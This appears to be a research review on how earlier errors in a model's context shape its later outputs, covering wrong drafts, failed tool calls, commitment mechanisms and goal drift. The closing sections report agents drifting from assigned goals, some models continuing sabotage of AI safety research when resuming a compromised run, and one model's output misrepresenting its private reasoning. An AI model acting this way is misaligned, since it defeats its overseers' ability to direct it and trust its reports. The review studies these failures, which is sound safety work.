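The second attempt changes one plus sign to a minus. The third requires five changes: deleting the plus that joins 4 and 2, inserting a plus that joins the product to 4, relabelling the division as an addition, and swapping the 8 and the 2, which counts as two relabellings. Both attempts are correct, so a small distance shows that an answer resembles the draft, not that it is wrong.

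For each problem, Cheng and colleagues measured how far a model's answers were from a wrong draft, both when the model had read the draft and when it had not. Across models, the answers were clearly closer to the draft when the model had read it. This remained true when the prompt no longer invited the model to reuse sound ideas.

Some of the closeness to the draft may arise because models made more mistakes after reading one, and wrong answers to the same four numbers may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to copying. More frequent failure cannot explain all of it, because the closeness generally persisted across the models in attempts where the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In those attempts, GPT-OSS-20B solved 79.0 percent of the puzzles, about as many as without a draft (78.5 percent).

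### When the draft is known to be wrong

A model might copy a draft's mistakes because it doesn't notice them. To test this, Cheng and colleagues changed the prompt to state repeatedly that the draft's final answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it. They also separately analyzed the ordinary runs in which the model itself had given the verdict "Incorrect". The results below show the percent correct on the AIME 2024 problems with one wrong draft.

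| Model | No draft | Draft without a label | Draft labelled wrong | Draft the model judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 93.3 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 | 53.1 | 60.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 41.9 | 54.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 28.5 |

The label recovered about half of the loss for the Nemotron models, less for Qwen3-32B, and none for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it on all four competition sets. This may be partly because the labelled prompt still included the instruction to walk through the draft, and the instruction to check had already hurt the GPT-OSS models on competition problems. But on the Game of 24, the label raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 42 to 74 percent, close to the 78 percent it scored without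 a draft.

On the general-knowledge questions, five of the six models did better with a wrong draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues point out that these questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. An accurate label also rules out one option on a multiple-choice question, which would raise the score of a model guessing at random among four options from 25 to 33 percent.

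The last column is hard to compare with the others because a model is more likely to spot the mistake on problems, and in attempts, where it is already doing well. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It should raise the scores, yet GPT-OSS-20B solved only 28.5 percent of the problems in runs where it had recognised the error. Where the Nemotron models scored higher than they did without a draft, the difference may reflect the selection as much as any benefit from the draft. At least in some models, then, recognising an error and escaping its influence are separate abilities.

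### Repeated refinement and majority voting

Developers often have a model improve its answer over several rounds, reading its previous answer each time. Cheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, the model that wrong drafts harmed most. The model wrote its first answer without a draft, then saw its previous answer in each later round, whether right or wrong. Averaged over 16 runs, accuracy declined gradually from round to round. When they instead drew independent answers and took the most common one (majority voting), accuracy rose steadily with the number of answers.

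Voting depends on the answers being independent. If each answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, at least three of five independent answers will be right 68 percent of the time, and voting does even better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If the later answers only repeat the first, voting is no more accurate than using the first answer alone.

Whether refinement helps or hurts depends on two rates. Let p be the share of right answers in one round, a the chance of a right answer after reading a right one, and b the chance after reading a wrong one. The share in the next round is

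a × p + b × (1 − p)

For GPT-OSS-20B on the AIME 2024 problems, p is 0.52 and b is 0.175. To avoid losing accuracy, the model must therefore keep at least 84 percent of its right answers when it rereads them (a ≥ 0.84). With the prompt that does not demand a check, b rises to 0.41 and the threshold for a falls to 0.62. These thresholds are rough, because the calculation treats all problems as equally hard and takes b from drafts that other models wrote. But they show that the wording of the refinement prompt could determine whether a model improves or gets worse. Cheng and colleagues observed the decline in a single model, which they chose because it was especially vulnerable.

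### The same mistake repeated

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, June 2026) tested ten models on ten tasks in two situations. In the first, the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. In the second, the conversation already contains one or more turns in which the model appears to have given a wrong answer, and the user repeats the question without commenting on the mistake.

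Three of the ten models were proprietary (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). On 43 problems about shapes in space, their accuracy fell by an average of 39 percent after a wrong suggestion from the user and 37 percent after wrong answers in their own earlier turns. On 50 programming problems that each model had failed at its first try, the losses were 45 and 36 percent. The programming test therefore concentrates on hard cases, as the contextual-drag experiments do.

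Nam and colleagues then varied the number of earlier wrong turns for three small open-weight models on six multiple-choice tests. One wrong turn lowered accuracy by 10 to 42 percent, and five lowered it by 24 to 62 percent. Accuracy fell almost steadily as the number of wrong turns grew. The models' wrong choices also became more likely to match the wrong answer in the context. On hard science questions with four options, 45 to 87 percent of wrong choices matched it after two wrong turns, depending on the model, and 75 to 99 percent matched it after ten. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match 33 percent of the time, so some of the matches after two turns are coincidence.

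A model's accuracy on a question without help correlated only weakly with its accuracy after seeing wrong answers, so being good at a question gave little protection against them. The correlation generally weakened as the number of wrong turns grew.

These results are weaker evidence about reasoning models than Cheng and colleagues' results. GPT-4.1 and the seven open-weight models do not write a long chain of thought before answering, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited to 2,048 reasoning tokens. The models were also not told to check the earlier answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to check and had a far higher token limit, it lost only 5 points on the AIME 2024 problems after one wrong draft.

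### Why the running sum gave a different result

Sinha and colleagues suggested that the Qwen3 models might have withstood errors because the harness removed their earlier reasoning from the context. But Cheng and colleagues also removed the reasoning from the drafts, and Qwen3-32B still lost 24 points on the AIME 2024 problems. Removing earlier reasoning is therefore not enough to protect a model. However, the running-sum task left only a number from each turn in the context, while the drafts contained a full written solution with its steps and justification.

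A wrong answer misleads a model more when it comes with an argument. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it otherwise almost always answered correctly, along with a note naming a wrong option. With its reasoning mode off, the model answered 11 to 22 percent of questions incorrectly when the note only named the option, depending on where the note appeared in the prompt. When the note also contained a persuasive false argument, the error rate was 40 to 67 percent.

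The two experiments also score answers differently. Turn accuracy in the running-sum task gave full credit for adding correctly to a wrong earlier sum, whereas Cheng and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it followed the draft's mistake. A model that relied on its context could therefore get a perfect score in the first experiment and lose a lot of accuracy in the second.

Finally, the running-sum task never asked the same question twice. Rodionov and colleagues tested something similar by asking models a hard problem after they had answered an unrelated one in the same conversation. Accuracy was 0.3 to 8.4 points lower than when the problem was asked alone, a smaller drop than most of the open-weight models showed with a wrong draft. They did not separate right earlier answers from wrong ones, so this is the effect of an unrelated history in general. The result fits the view that an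 error does most harm when it answers the current question. Confirming that view would require showing the same reasoning model the same errors and changing only whether the next question repeats the old one.

### Does it matter who made the error?

An error in the context can hurt a model whether or not the model wrote it, and most of the evidence above is about errors it did not write. GPT-OSS-20B, which lost the most, was not an anchor model, so every wrong draft it read in the main experiment came from another model. The prompt presented the drafts as solutions to consider, without naming an author. Only the refinement experiment gave a model its own earlier answers, and it had no matching test with another model's answers.

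The comparison in *Pigeonholing* is closer, but it changes more than who wrote the earlier answer. In the programming test, the wrong answer appeared five times in the model's turns and only once in the user's, yet the user's single suggestion did more damage. On controversial questions, however, the model's own turns had the larger effect. Models switched from their usual position in 28 percent of answers when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18 percent when the user expressed it.

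Ni varied the apparent author of an answer while keeping its text fixed. Qwen3.5-27B first answered each question with an explanation. In a new run, the model read this text either as its own previous turn or as a worked solution by another participant. A note from a further participant then recommended an option, and the model had to keep or change the answer.

When the recorded answer was right, showing it to the model removed most of the effect of a note that recommended a wrong option without an argument, and about half of the effect when the note included a false argument. The protection was similar whether or not the answer was labelled as the model's own. Showing a wrong answer also made the model less likely to correct it. A note naming the right option led the model to correct 80 percent of its wrong answers when it could not see them, but only 23 percent when it could. This suggests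 that an answer in the context influences the model through its content, and that presenting it as the model's own adds little.

In a related test, attributing the wrong note to a professor or the session's organiser, rather than to another participant, raised the error rate by 10 points or more. Ni's results come from one model with its reasoning mode off. The model had written the text in both conditions, so the experiment tests the effect of the label, not whether a model's own phrasing is especially persuasive to it.

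*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in a reply they were still writing, although they corrected the same errors in outside input. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5 percent across 14 open-weight models without a reasoning mode, according to the summary in *Cross-Context Review* (2026). On one set of arithmetic problems, models used almost three times as many correction words after errors from outside as after errors in their own output. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error often led the models to correct it, so they had the ability to do so.

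These findings need not contradict Ni's. In the benchmark, the model's task changes along with the apparent author, because a model has to continue its own unfinished reply but respond to a text from a user. Ni's model read a finished answer in both conditions and had to decide whether to keep it. The benchmark also includes natural errors, but only ones the model left uncorrected, so the score for the model's own output is zero by construction and only the inserted errors allow a fair comparison.

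Reasoning models seem better at repairing errors in a reply they are still writing. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to find flaws in the written reasoning of small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On 350 mathematics problems, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8 percent of the cases with at least one flaw, compared with 17.8 percent for ordinary models. On logic questions, reasoning models did worse, with 11.1 percent compared with 24.5 percent for ordinary models. The flaws include lucky guesses, defined as right answers with wrong reasoning, so some of the models that reached the right answer may not have repaired anything.

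## How an earlier output changes the next one inside the model

An earlier output may affect the next one through at least three mechanisms. The model may copy strings already in its context. It may keep later statements consistent with an answer it has already given, which is usually called commitment. Or it may treat the context as evidence about the kind of text or speaker it is continuing, and write what such a speaker would write next. Counting a model's mistakes in different contexts shows that an earlier output has an effect, but not which mechanism causes it. The mechanisms predict different results when an experimenter rewords an error, attributes it to someone else or marks it as wrong.

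### Copying

In 2019 Ari Holtzman and colleagues described how generated text tends to become repetitive, which they called degeneration. In 2022 Jin Xu and colleagues reported that repetition reinforces itself. According to *Feedback That Backfires*, they found that the more often a sentence has appeared in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again.

An occasional repeat can turn into a loop if each repeat makes the next one more likely. If a model always had a 10 percent chance of repeating a sentence, it would write the sentence three more times in a row in 0.1 percent of cases. If the chance rose from 10 percent to 50 and then to 90, this would happen in 4.5 percent of cases, and the model would then seldom leave the loop.

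Attention heads are small components of a Transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position, and some of them help the model copy earlier text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes one type, the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. If the current token appeared earlier in the context, an induction head finds the token that followed it there and makes that token more likely to come next. So once an agent has written the first few tokens of an earlier command, induction heads make the rest of it more likely, whether or not the command worked.

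The same heads are also useful. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises Olsson's finding that disabling induction heads removes most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its context. It also cites an experiment in which researchers removed heads one at a time, starting with those that copied least. Copying ability fell from the start, almost in proportion to the number of heads removed. Nearly all heads therefore seem to contribute to copying, so a developer can't simply switch it off.

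Copying weakens with distance. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters reproduced a random sequence less accurately the further back it appeared, even within the length of text they had trained on.

### The corrective gain of a failed tool call

The error message that follows a failed tool call should discourage an agent from trying the same call again. Esmail Gumaan measured whether it does in *Feedback That Backfires*. Let C be the context before the attempt, a the call that fails, and o the error message. The corrective gain is

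G = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C, a, o)

where p(a | C) is the probability that the model writes the whole call a after reading C. A positive gain means that the record of the failure makes the model less likely to write the call again. A negative gain means that it makes a repeat more likely.

The record adds two things to the context, the text of the call and the information that it failed. To separate them, Gumaan also scored the call after a neutral message n, which acknowledges the call without reporting success or failure. This gives two terms that add up to −G:

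copying term = log p(a | C, a, n) − log p(a | C)

meaning term = log p(a | C, a, o) − log p(a | C, a, n)

The main experiment used a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as finding contacts and writing files. Gumaan produced the failing calls by altering correct ones in fixed ways, such as dropping a required argument or writing a date in the wrong format, so every model received the same mistakes. The averages for the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, were as follows.

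| What the context contains | Log-probability of the failed call, compared with before the attempt |
|---|---|
| No attempt yet | 0 |
| The call and a neutral message | +11.67 nats |
| The call and its error message | +13.91 nats |

The copying term is 11.67 and the meaning term is 13.91 − 11.67 = 2.24, so the corrective gain is −13.91. If the error message had discouraged a repeat, the figure in the last row would be lower than the one above it. An increase of 13.91 nats multiplies the probability of the whole call by about a million, for example from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The factor is so large because a call has about 20 tokens and the probability of each roughly doubles.

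Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the gain was negative for all of them. It averaged −17.38 nats, or about −1.03 nats per token, which makes each token of the failed call 2.8 times as likely. The copying term accounted for 83 percent of the increase. Among four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

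With greedy decoding, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in an average of 19 percent of cases after the failure and never before it. The rate varied widely between models. Two of the three SmolLM2 models reproduced the call in more than 40 percent of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did. A higher probability of repeating a call therefore doesn't always lead a model to repeat it under greedy decoding.

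Copying also raised the log-probability of the correct call, which shares most of its tokens with the failed one. The average increase was 4.30 nats, much less than for the failed call. The copying term also grows when a call fails more than once. In two of the models, a second failure of the same call added 3.33 nats to the log-probability of writing it again, and a third added another 0.70. A smaller second increase is expected as the probability approaches its limit of 1.

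Error messages did little to stop these models from repeating a call. When Gumaan replaced the error message with one reporting success, only the smallest model became clearly more likely to repeat the call. Three other models were clearly more likely to repeat it after the error message, possibly because the message names the tool and the faulty argument again.

Three of the models also repaired short Python programs, with real output from the Python interpreter as feedback. The gain was again about −1 nat per token. Here the error messages did make a repeat slightly less likely, but the copying term was typically about 60 times as large as this effect.

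Gumaan tested no large models because all the experiments ran on a laptop without a graphics processor. SmolLM2 was the only model family tested at more than one size, and its gain weakened from −23.92 nats at 135 million parameters to −18.62 at 360 million and −13.91 at 1.7 billion. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against relying on it.

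Experiments on larger models have measured copying in ways that don't give a corrective gain. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) found that, with prompts of 8,000 tokens, between 20 and 44 percent of the three-item sequences in seven models' reasoning repeated text from the prompt. With 64,000 tokens, the share rose to 30 percent for Claude, the least affected model, and to 71 percent for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Large models evidently still copy a lot, but much of this could be useful quotation of the problem, and the copied text was not the models' own failed work.

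### Commitment to a stated answer

A false claim can also affect later sentences that share no wording with it. Suppose a museum opened in 1920, when its founder was 40, but a model writes that it opened in 1890. If the model is then asked for the founder's birth year, it may answer 1850, which is consistent with the false opening date, instead of 1880.

In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues called this pattern hallucination snowballing, where a hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported statement. *Self-Correction Bench* summarises their finding as a tendency for later text to agree with an initial false claim.

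Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one false claim follows another in long answers by Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the model with 0.6 billion parameters, a false claim was 1.08 times as likely after a false claim as after a true one. The ratio rose with model size, reaching 1.71 at 8 billion parameters. The figures include only answers with both true and false claims, to limit the influence of topics on which a model knew almost nothing.

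A rising ratio need not mean that larger models make more false claims. The chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74 percent in the smallest model to 29 percent in the largest. The smallest model could not have matched the largest model's ratio of 1.71, because 1.71 times 74 percent is more than 100 percent. The two-rate formula for persistent errors implies that about 37 percent of the largest model's claims would be false in the long run, compared with 29 percent if a false claim had no effect on the next one. For the smallest model, the figures are about 79 and 74 percent. Larger models make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors may come from earlier ones.

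Two false claims in a row don't show that the first caused the second, because a hard passage in the answer could produce both. Chakrabarti therefore intervened during generation. Where the model disagreed strongly with a larger reference model, the procedure reduced the probability of tokens on which they disagreed unusually. This lowered the rate of later false claims by 35 to 74 percent in six models. The result shows that later errors were avoidable, but the larger model supplied information that the smaller one may have lacked. The experiment also left the earlier claim in place, so it can't show how much that claim contributed to the later errors.

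The model's uncertainty gives little warning after a false claim because it soon falls again, even though the claim is still false. Chakrabarti found that uncertainty about the next token rose at the first false claim and fell halfway back within one token, while disagreement with the larger model took 3 to 5 tokens to halve.

Often a model could have started with the right answer but chose a wrong one, and the later text followed from it. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) covered 18 models and found that instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions) gave the correct concept a probability of at least 20 percent at the decisive step in 16 to 47 percent of their hallucinations.

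Reasoning before an answer does not always prevent this. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) quotes reasoning in which GPT-OSS-20B first suggested that a researcher "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then invented supporting details and became more confident in the wrong answer. In *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), later reasoning steps often attended to earlier hallucinated ones, which made the errors harder to correct. These observations are consistent with commitment, but neither study changed the first claim to test its effect.

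In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers intervened more directly by shifting a model's internal state towards a wrong answer. The model then wrote reasoning that contained invented support or did not justify the answer it gave. Stronger shifts also increased false statements in general, so commitment to the wrong answer may not explain all of the flawed reasoning.

A simpler experiment varies only whether a model can see its earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice supposedly from another model and let it answer again. The model changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent of the time when it was visible.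 When the first answer was visible and the advice agreed with it or was blank, the model never changed its answer.

Copying could produce the same result, because both turns ask the model to name one of the same two options. The second question has to differ from the first to separate commitment from copying.

### The commitment direction

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) used pairs of yes/no questions about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". The 3,600 ordered pairs covered 120 subjects, including activities, foods, animals and social groups. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question and measured how this changed its answer to the second.

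The log-odds of "Yes" is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "No". It is 0 when the two are equally likely. The coupling of a pair is

κ = log-odds of "Yes" to the second question after a first answer of "Yes" − log-odds after a first answer of "No"

The following probabilities are invented to illustrate one pair.

| Inserted answer to "Is chess a sport?" | Probability of "Yes" to "Is chess physically demanding?" | Log-odds |
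|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 0 |
| No | 20% | −1.39 |

The coupling is 0 − (−1.39) = 1.39, so the first answer makes the same answer to the second question more likely. Other questions could have negative coupling. For example, a model that has called chess a sport might be less likely to say that it is mainly a hobby. If the models just copied the word "Yes", almost all couplings would be positive, but in 15 of the 22 models fewer than half were. Of the other seven, Qwen3-0.6B looks most like plain copying. Every pair had a positive coupling, and the first answer changed the probability of "Yes" by an average of 71 percentage points.

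Armstrong compared the models' internal states to find out how the first answer influences the second. For each token, a Transformer keeps a long list of numbers, which each layer reads and updates. The commitment direction of a question is the difference between these numbers after "Yes" and after "No", measured at the answer. The coupling between two questions tended to be more positive when their directions were similar. The rank correlation between similarity and coupling was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model.

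Armstrong then averaged the directions of many questions into one shared direction and removed the variation along it in the layers where later tokens use the first answer. At most 17 percent of the coupling remained in any of the 22 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the instruction-tuned models, removing a random direction left at least 75 percent of it. This is strong evidence that the effect of the answer passes through the shared direction.

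It is weaker evidence for a drive to remain consistent. By construction, the direction records whether the last answer was "Yes" or "No", so removing it may erase the model's record of its answer. Removing it also affected single questions with no earlier answer. Even a gentler version that left the first token of the context unchanged reversed 34 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers to these questions and 40 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's. The inserted answers were also judgements rather than known errors, so coupling measures the influence of earlier answers, not mistakes.

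In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, ten attention heads were enough to carry the whole effect of the direction. In the models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the effect was spread over many more heads, and the ten most important carried only 28 to 40 percent of it. Instruction tuning also changed the effect of the direction. Armstrong shifted the models' states towards "Yes" along the direction and counted the questions for which this made a "Yes" less likely. This happened for 0 to 21 percent of questions in three base models, which had no instruction tuning, and for 14 to 49 percent in their tuned versions.

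### Inference about the writer

In one experiment, Armstrong changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was given the usual prompt, which described it as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey, 12 percent of the pairs had a positive coupling. When the prompt described it as a helpful assistant, 81 percent did. This reversal is not typical, because the other five models Armstrong compared this way used largely the same attention heads under both prompts.

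The reversal shows that the same earlier answer can affect the model differently depending on who the model is supposed to be. One explanation is that the model uses the whole context to infer what kind of speaker it is continuing. Armstrong describes related work by Eric Bigelow and colleagues, who treat learning from examples in the context as updating a belief about hidden concepts. In that account, an earlier answer is further evidence about those concepts.

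This mechanism could explain part of the decline in accuracy in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task. The earlier calculation with careful and careless writers illustrated the mechanism but did not explain why one particular wrong number becomes the most likely reply.

*Self-Correction Bench* provides some indirect evidence from training data. In it, Ken Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in fine-tuning examples. In four collections for models without a reasoning mode, the median example contained none. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. A model trained on the first kind of text has seldom read a reply that corrects itself halfway through, so it may continue its own mistake instead of correcting it. Adding "Wait" after a mistake reduced the gap between how well models corrected their own errors and how well they corrected a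 user's by 89 percent on average, possibly because a correction naturally follows that word.

Tsui also looked for the difference inside two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models' internal state after an error in their own turn differed in a consistent direction from their state after the same error in the user's turn. Changing the state along this direction made the models correct more errors in their own turns. Tsui attributes the result to the role of the turn in the conversation rather than to authorship, because the experiment could not separate the role from the position of the text. The experiment also doesn't show that the models inferred anything about the writer. Direct evidence would require measuring the models' belief about the writer and changing it without changing the errors in the context.

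### What each mechanism predicts

Experimenters can test these mechanisms by changing the error in the context. The predictions below assume that one mechanism acts alone.

| Change to the error | Copying | Commitment | Inference about the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone rewords it | Much weaker effect, except where the wording overlaps | About the same effect | About the same effect |
| The context attributes it to another author | About the same effect | Weaker or no effect | Weaker if the context separates the speakers clearly |
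| The context marks it as wrong | About the same effect | Weaker, if the mark withdraws the answer | Depends on what the mark suggests about the writer |

Suppose careless writers leave an error unmarked ten times as often as careful ones, but mark an error as wrong only half as often. Under the third mechanism, an unmarked error makes the odds that the writer is careless ten times higher, while a marked error halves them. The same error could make a model more or less likely to err again, depending on whether it is marked as wrong.

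#### A reworded error

Gumaan's clearest test replaced the failed call in the record with a different wrong call and its own error message. In two small models, this made the original failed call 13.71 nats less likely than after the usual record, removing most of the increase in its likelihood. Some of the increase remained because both calls were altered versions of the same correct call and shared most of their tokens. This result fits copying, but the test changed the mistake as well as its wording, and a different mistake should also reduce the effect of commitment. Gumaan also tested a change to the harness that described the failure without quoting the call, which removed most of the increase too.

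Cheng and colleagues used tree edit distances to show that, in larger reasoning models, the resemblance between solutions to the Game of 24 extended to their structure. This does not rule out copying, because solutions with the same structure also share many symbols. A clean test would express the same wrong step in different words and notation while keeping the problem and model the same.

#### Another author's error

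Ni found that the named author of a finished answer made little difference, which fits copying better than a commitment that depends on authorship. But the blind spot for inserted errors in *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that authorship does matter. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also showed this blind spot, at 41 percent.

The effect seems smaller for errors that models make themselves. Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own text and presented them as a user's, and the models caught only 4 to 11 percent of them. They may have missed many of the others because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them, which relabeling the errors doesn't provide. Armstrong did not test first answers that came from a user, so the commitment direction may represent any recent "Yes" or "No", including a user's.

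#### An error marked as wrong

In Gumaan's small models, shortening the error message to a bare category, or adding a hint about the correct argument, had no measurable effect on the chance that the model would repeat the failed call. Quoting the failed call a second time inside the message raised the call's log-probability by a further 0.71 nats. These results are what we would expect if the model is copying, because marking a call as failed leaves its text in the context.

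In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling a draft as wrong helped GPT-OSS-20B on the Game of 24 but not on competition problems. Copying alone does not explain this difference.

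## Drift from the assigned goal after earlier departures

In the experiments described so far, a model gave wrong answers to a question it was still trying to answer. An agent can also stop pursuing the objective in its instructions, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time.

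A drifting agent may carry out every step competently. For example, a coding agent that may change only certain files might gradually start to edit others. Each edit may work, so measuring step accuracy would not reveal the drift. To detect drift, an experimenter needs a task in which two goals call for different actions.

### The trading simulation

Arike and colleagues had the agent act as a portfolio manager at a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt set one goal, either to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio or to maximise profits. Each step represented a quarter, in which the agent read new share prices and traded through simulated tools. Some stocks served the emissions goal and others served the profit goal, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing, regardless of what it said.

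The researchers tried to cause drift in two ways. Under adversarial pressure, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never told it to change goals. In goal switching, the system prompt told the agent to pursue the other goal first, as a means to its main one, and to return to the main goal once the fund met a set condition.

They measured drift in purchases against a baseline run without pressure:

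drift through action = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ is the share of available money that the agent put into stocks serving its assigned goal, in the baseline run (b) and the test run (e). If that share was 80 percent in the baseline and 60 percent in the test, the agent's drift is 0.2. A second score, drift through inaction, applies to goal switching and compares how much of the final portfolio remains in stocks that the agent should have sold.

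All four models drifted under pressure when the prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which Arike and colleagues considered more capable, drifted most when the goal was profit. Adding sentences that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

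Goal switching was harder, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal, and drift grew in all four models as that phase got longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least. After 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, it still bought the right stocks, and its only error was keeping a few it should have sold. The models generally drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks.

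The agent did nothing wrong in the temporary phase, because it was following its instructions. A long record of actions that were right at the time was enough to make it less reliable at changing course later.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation to test newer models. Their score describes the state of the fund at each step:

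drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − W) / T

where G is the money in stocks that serve the goal, W the money in stocks that work against it, and T the total budget. A fund of $10 million with $8 million in the right stocks and $2 million in the wrong ones scores 0.2. An agent that corrects its portfolio can return to 0.

The newer models showed almost no drift when they ran the fund themselves for 30 steps under pressure. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model take over for ten steps after a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. In a similar test of goal switching, GPT-4o mini completed a temporary phase of 16 or 32 steps and then ten more steps before another model took over.

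| Model that took over | After 30 steps of pressure | After a 16-step temporary goal | After a 32-step temporary goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept to the goal | Recovered fully | Recovered fully |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept to the goal | Some drift remained | Some drift remained |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually named the goal but pursued it poorly | Recovered fully | Some drift remained |
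| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually named the goal but pursued it poorly | Some drift remained | Some drift remained |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Drift generally increased | Some drift remained | Some drift remained |
| Qwen3-235B | Drift generally increased | Some drift remained | Some drift remained |

"Recovered fully" means that the model consistently reached a score of 0 within ten steps. Only GPT-5.1 resisted in all three tests. Results for most models varied considerably between runs, and the pressure test used a single drifted run, so the ranking below GPT-5.1 is uncertain.

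The new model inherits GPT-4o mini's portfolio as well as its record. After the 32-step phase, most models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held, and because the same models recovered fully in other settings. But part of the score reflects the state of the fund rather than any continuing influence of the text, much as faulty code caused later failures in the coding chains of Cuadron and Gupta. Giving the new model the same portfolio with an empty record would separate the two effects. The inherited portfolio cannot explain why Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning made the drift worse, because they did so by making new trades in the wrong direction.

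Some of the drift also came from an ambiguous prompt. GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only when the prompt stated outright that the budget included existing holdings. This wording made little difference for the other models.

Drift was milder in a second environment, where the agent sorted a hospital's emergency queue. It had to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths among the waiting patients pushed it to favour the sickest. When models took over a drifted run under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than trading, but the runs may also have differed in length, and models may hold different values about the two choices.

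In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the original system prompt to call for low emissions. The model continued from its own record, in which it now appeared to have ignored its instructions from the start. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

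### Resuming a run after misconduct

The trading agent violated only its instructions, but developers also test what a model does when its context contains something closer to sabotage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports tests in which an outside group cast the model as a research agent inside an AI company. In some runs the agent started from scratch, and in others it had to continue from a record that already contained reasoning or small actions that compromised AI safety research.

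The testers found no case of Mythos Preview compromising the research when it started from a clean state. When resuming a compromised run, an earlier version of the model actively continued the attempt in 12 percent of cases and a later version did so in 7 percent. The rate was 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models declined to continue in the large majority of cases, but the compromised record raised the rate from zero.

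In runs where the model continued the earlier misconduct, Mythos Preview's output misrepresented its private reasoning 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.6 and 8 percent for Sonnet 4.6. This mismatch makes continued misconduct harder to notice for anyone who reads only the output. Anthropic was disappointed that Mythos Preview was susceptible to records of earlier misconduct but considers this a fairly narrow weakness.

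A continuation rate matters more in practice when more runs go wrong in the first place. If one in 1,000 runs contained the start of such an attempt when another model took over, a continuation rate of 7 percent would lead to further misconduct in about 7 in 100,000 runs. If a model never starts such attempts and never takes over runs from a model that does, its continuation rate has no effect. The testers caution that it is unclear whether models would encounter these contexts in real use.

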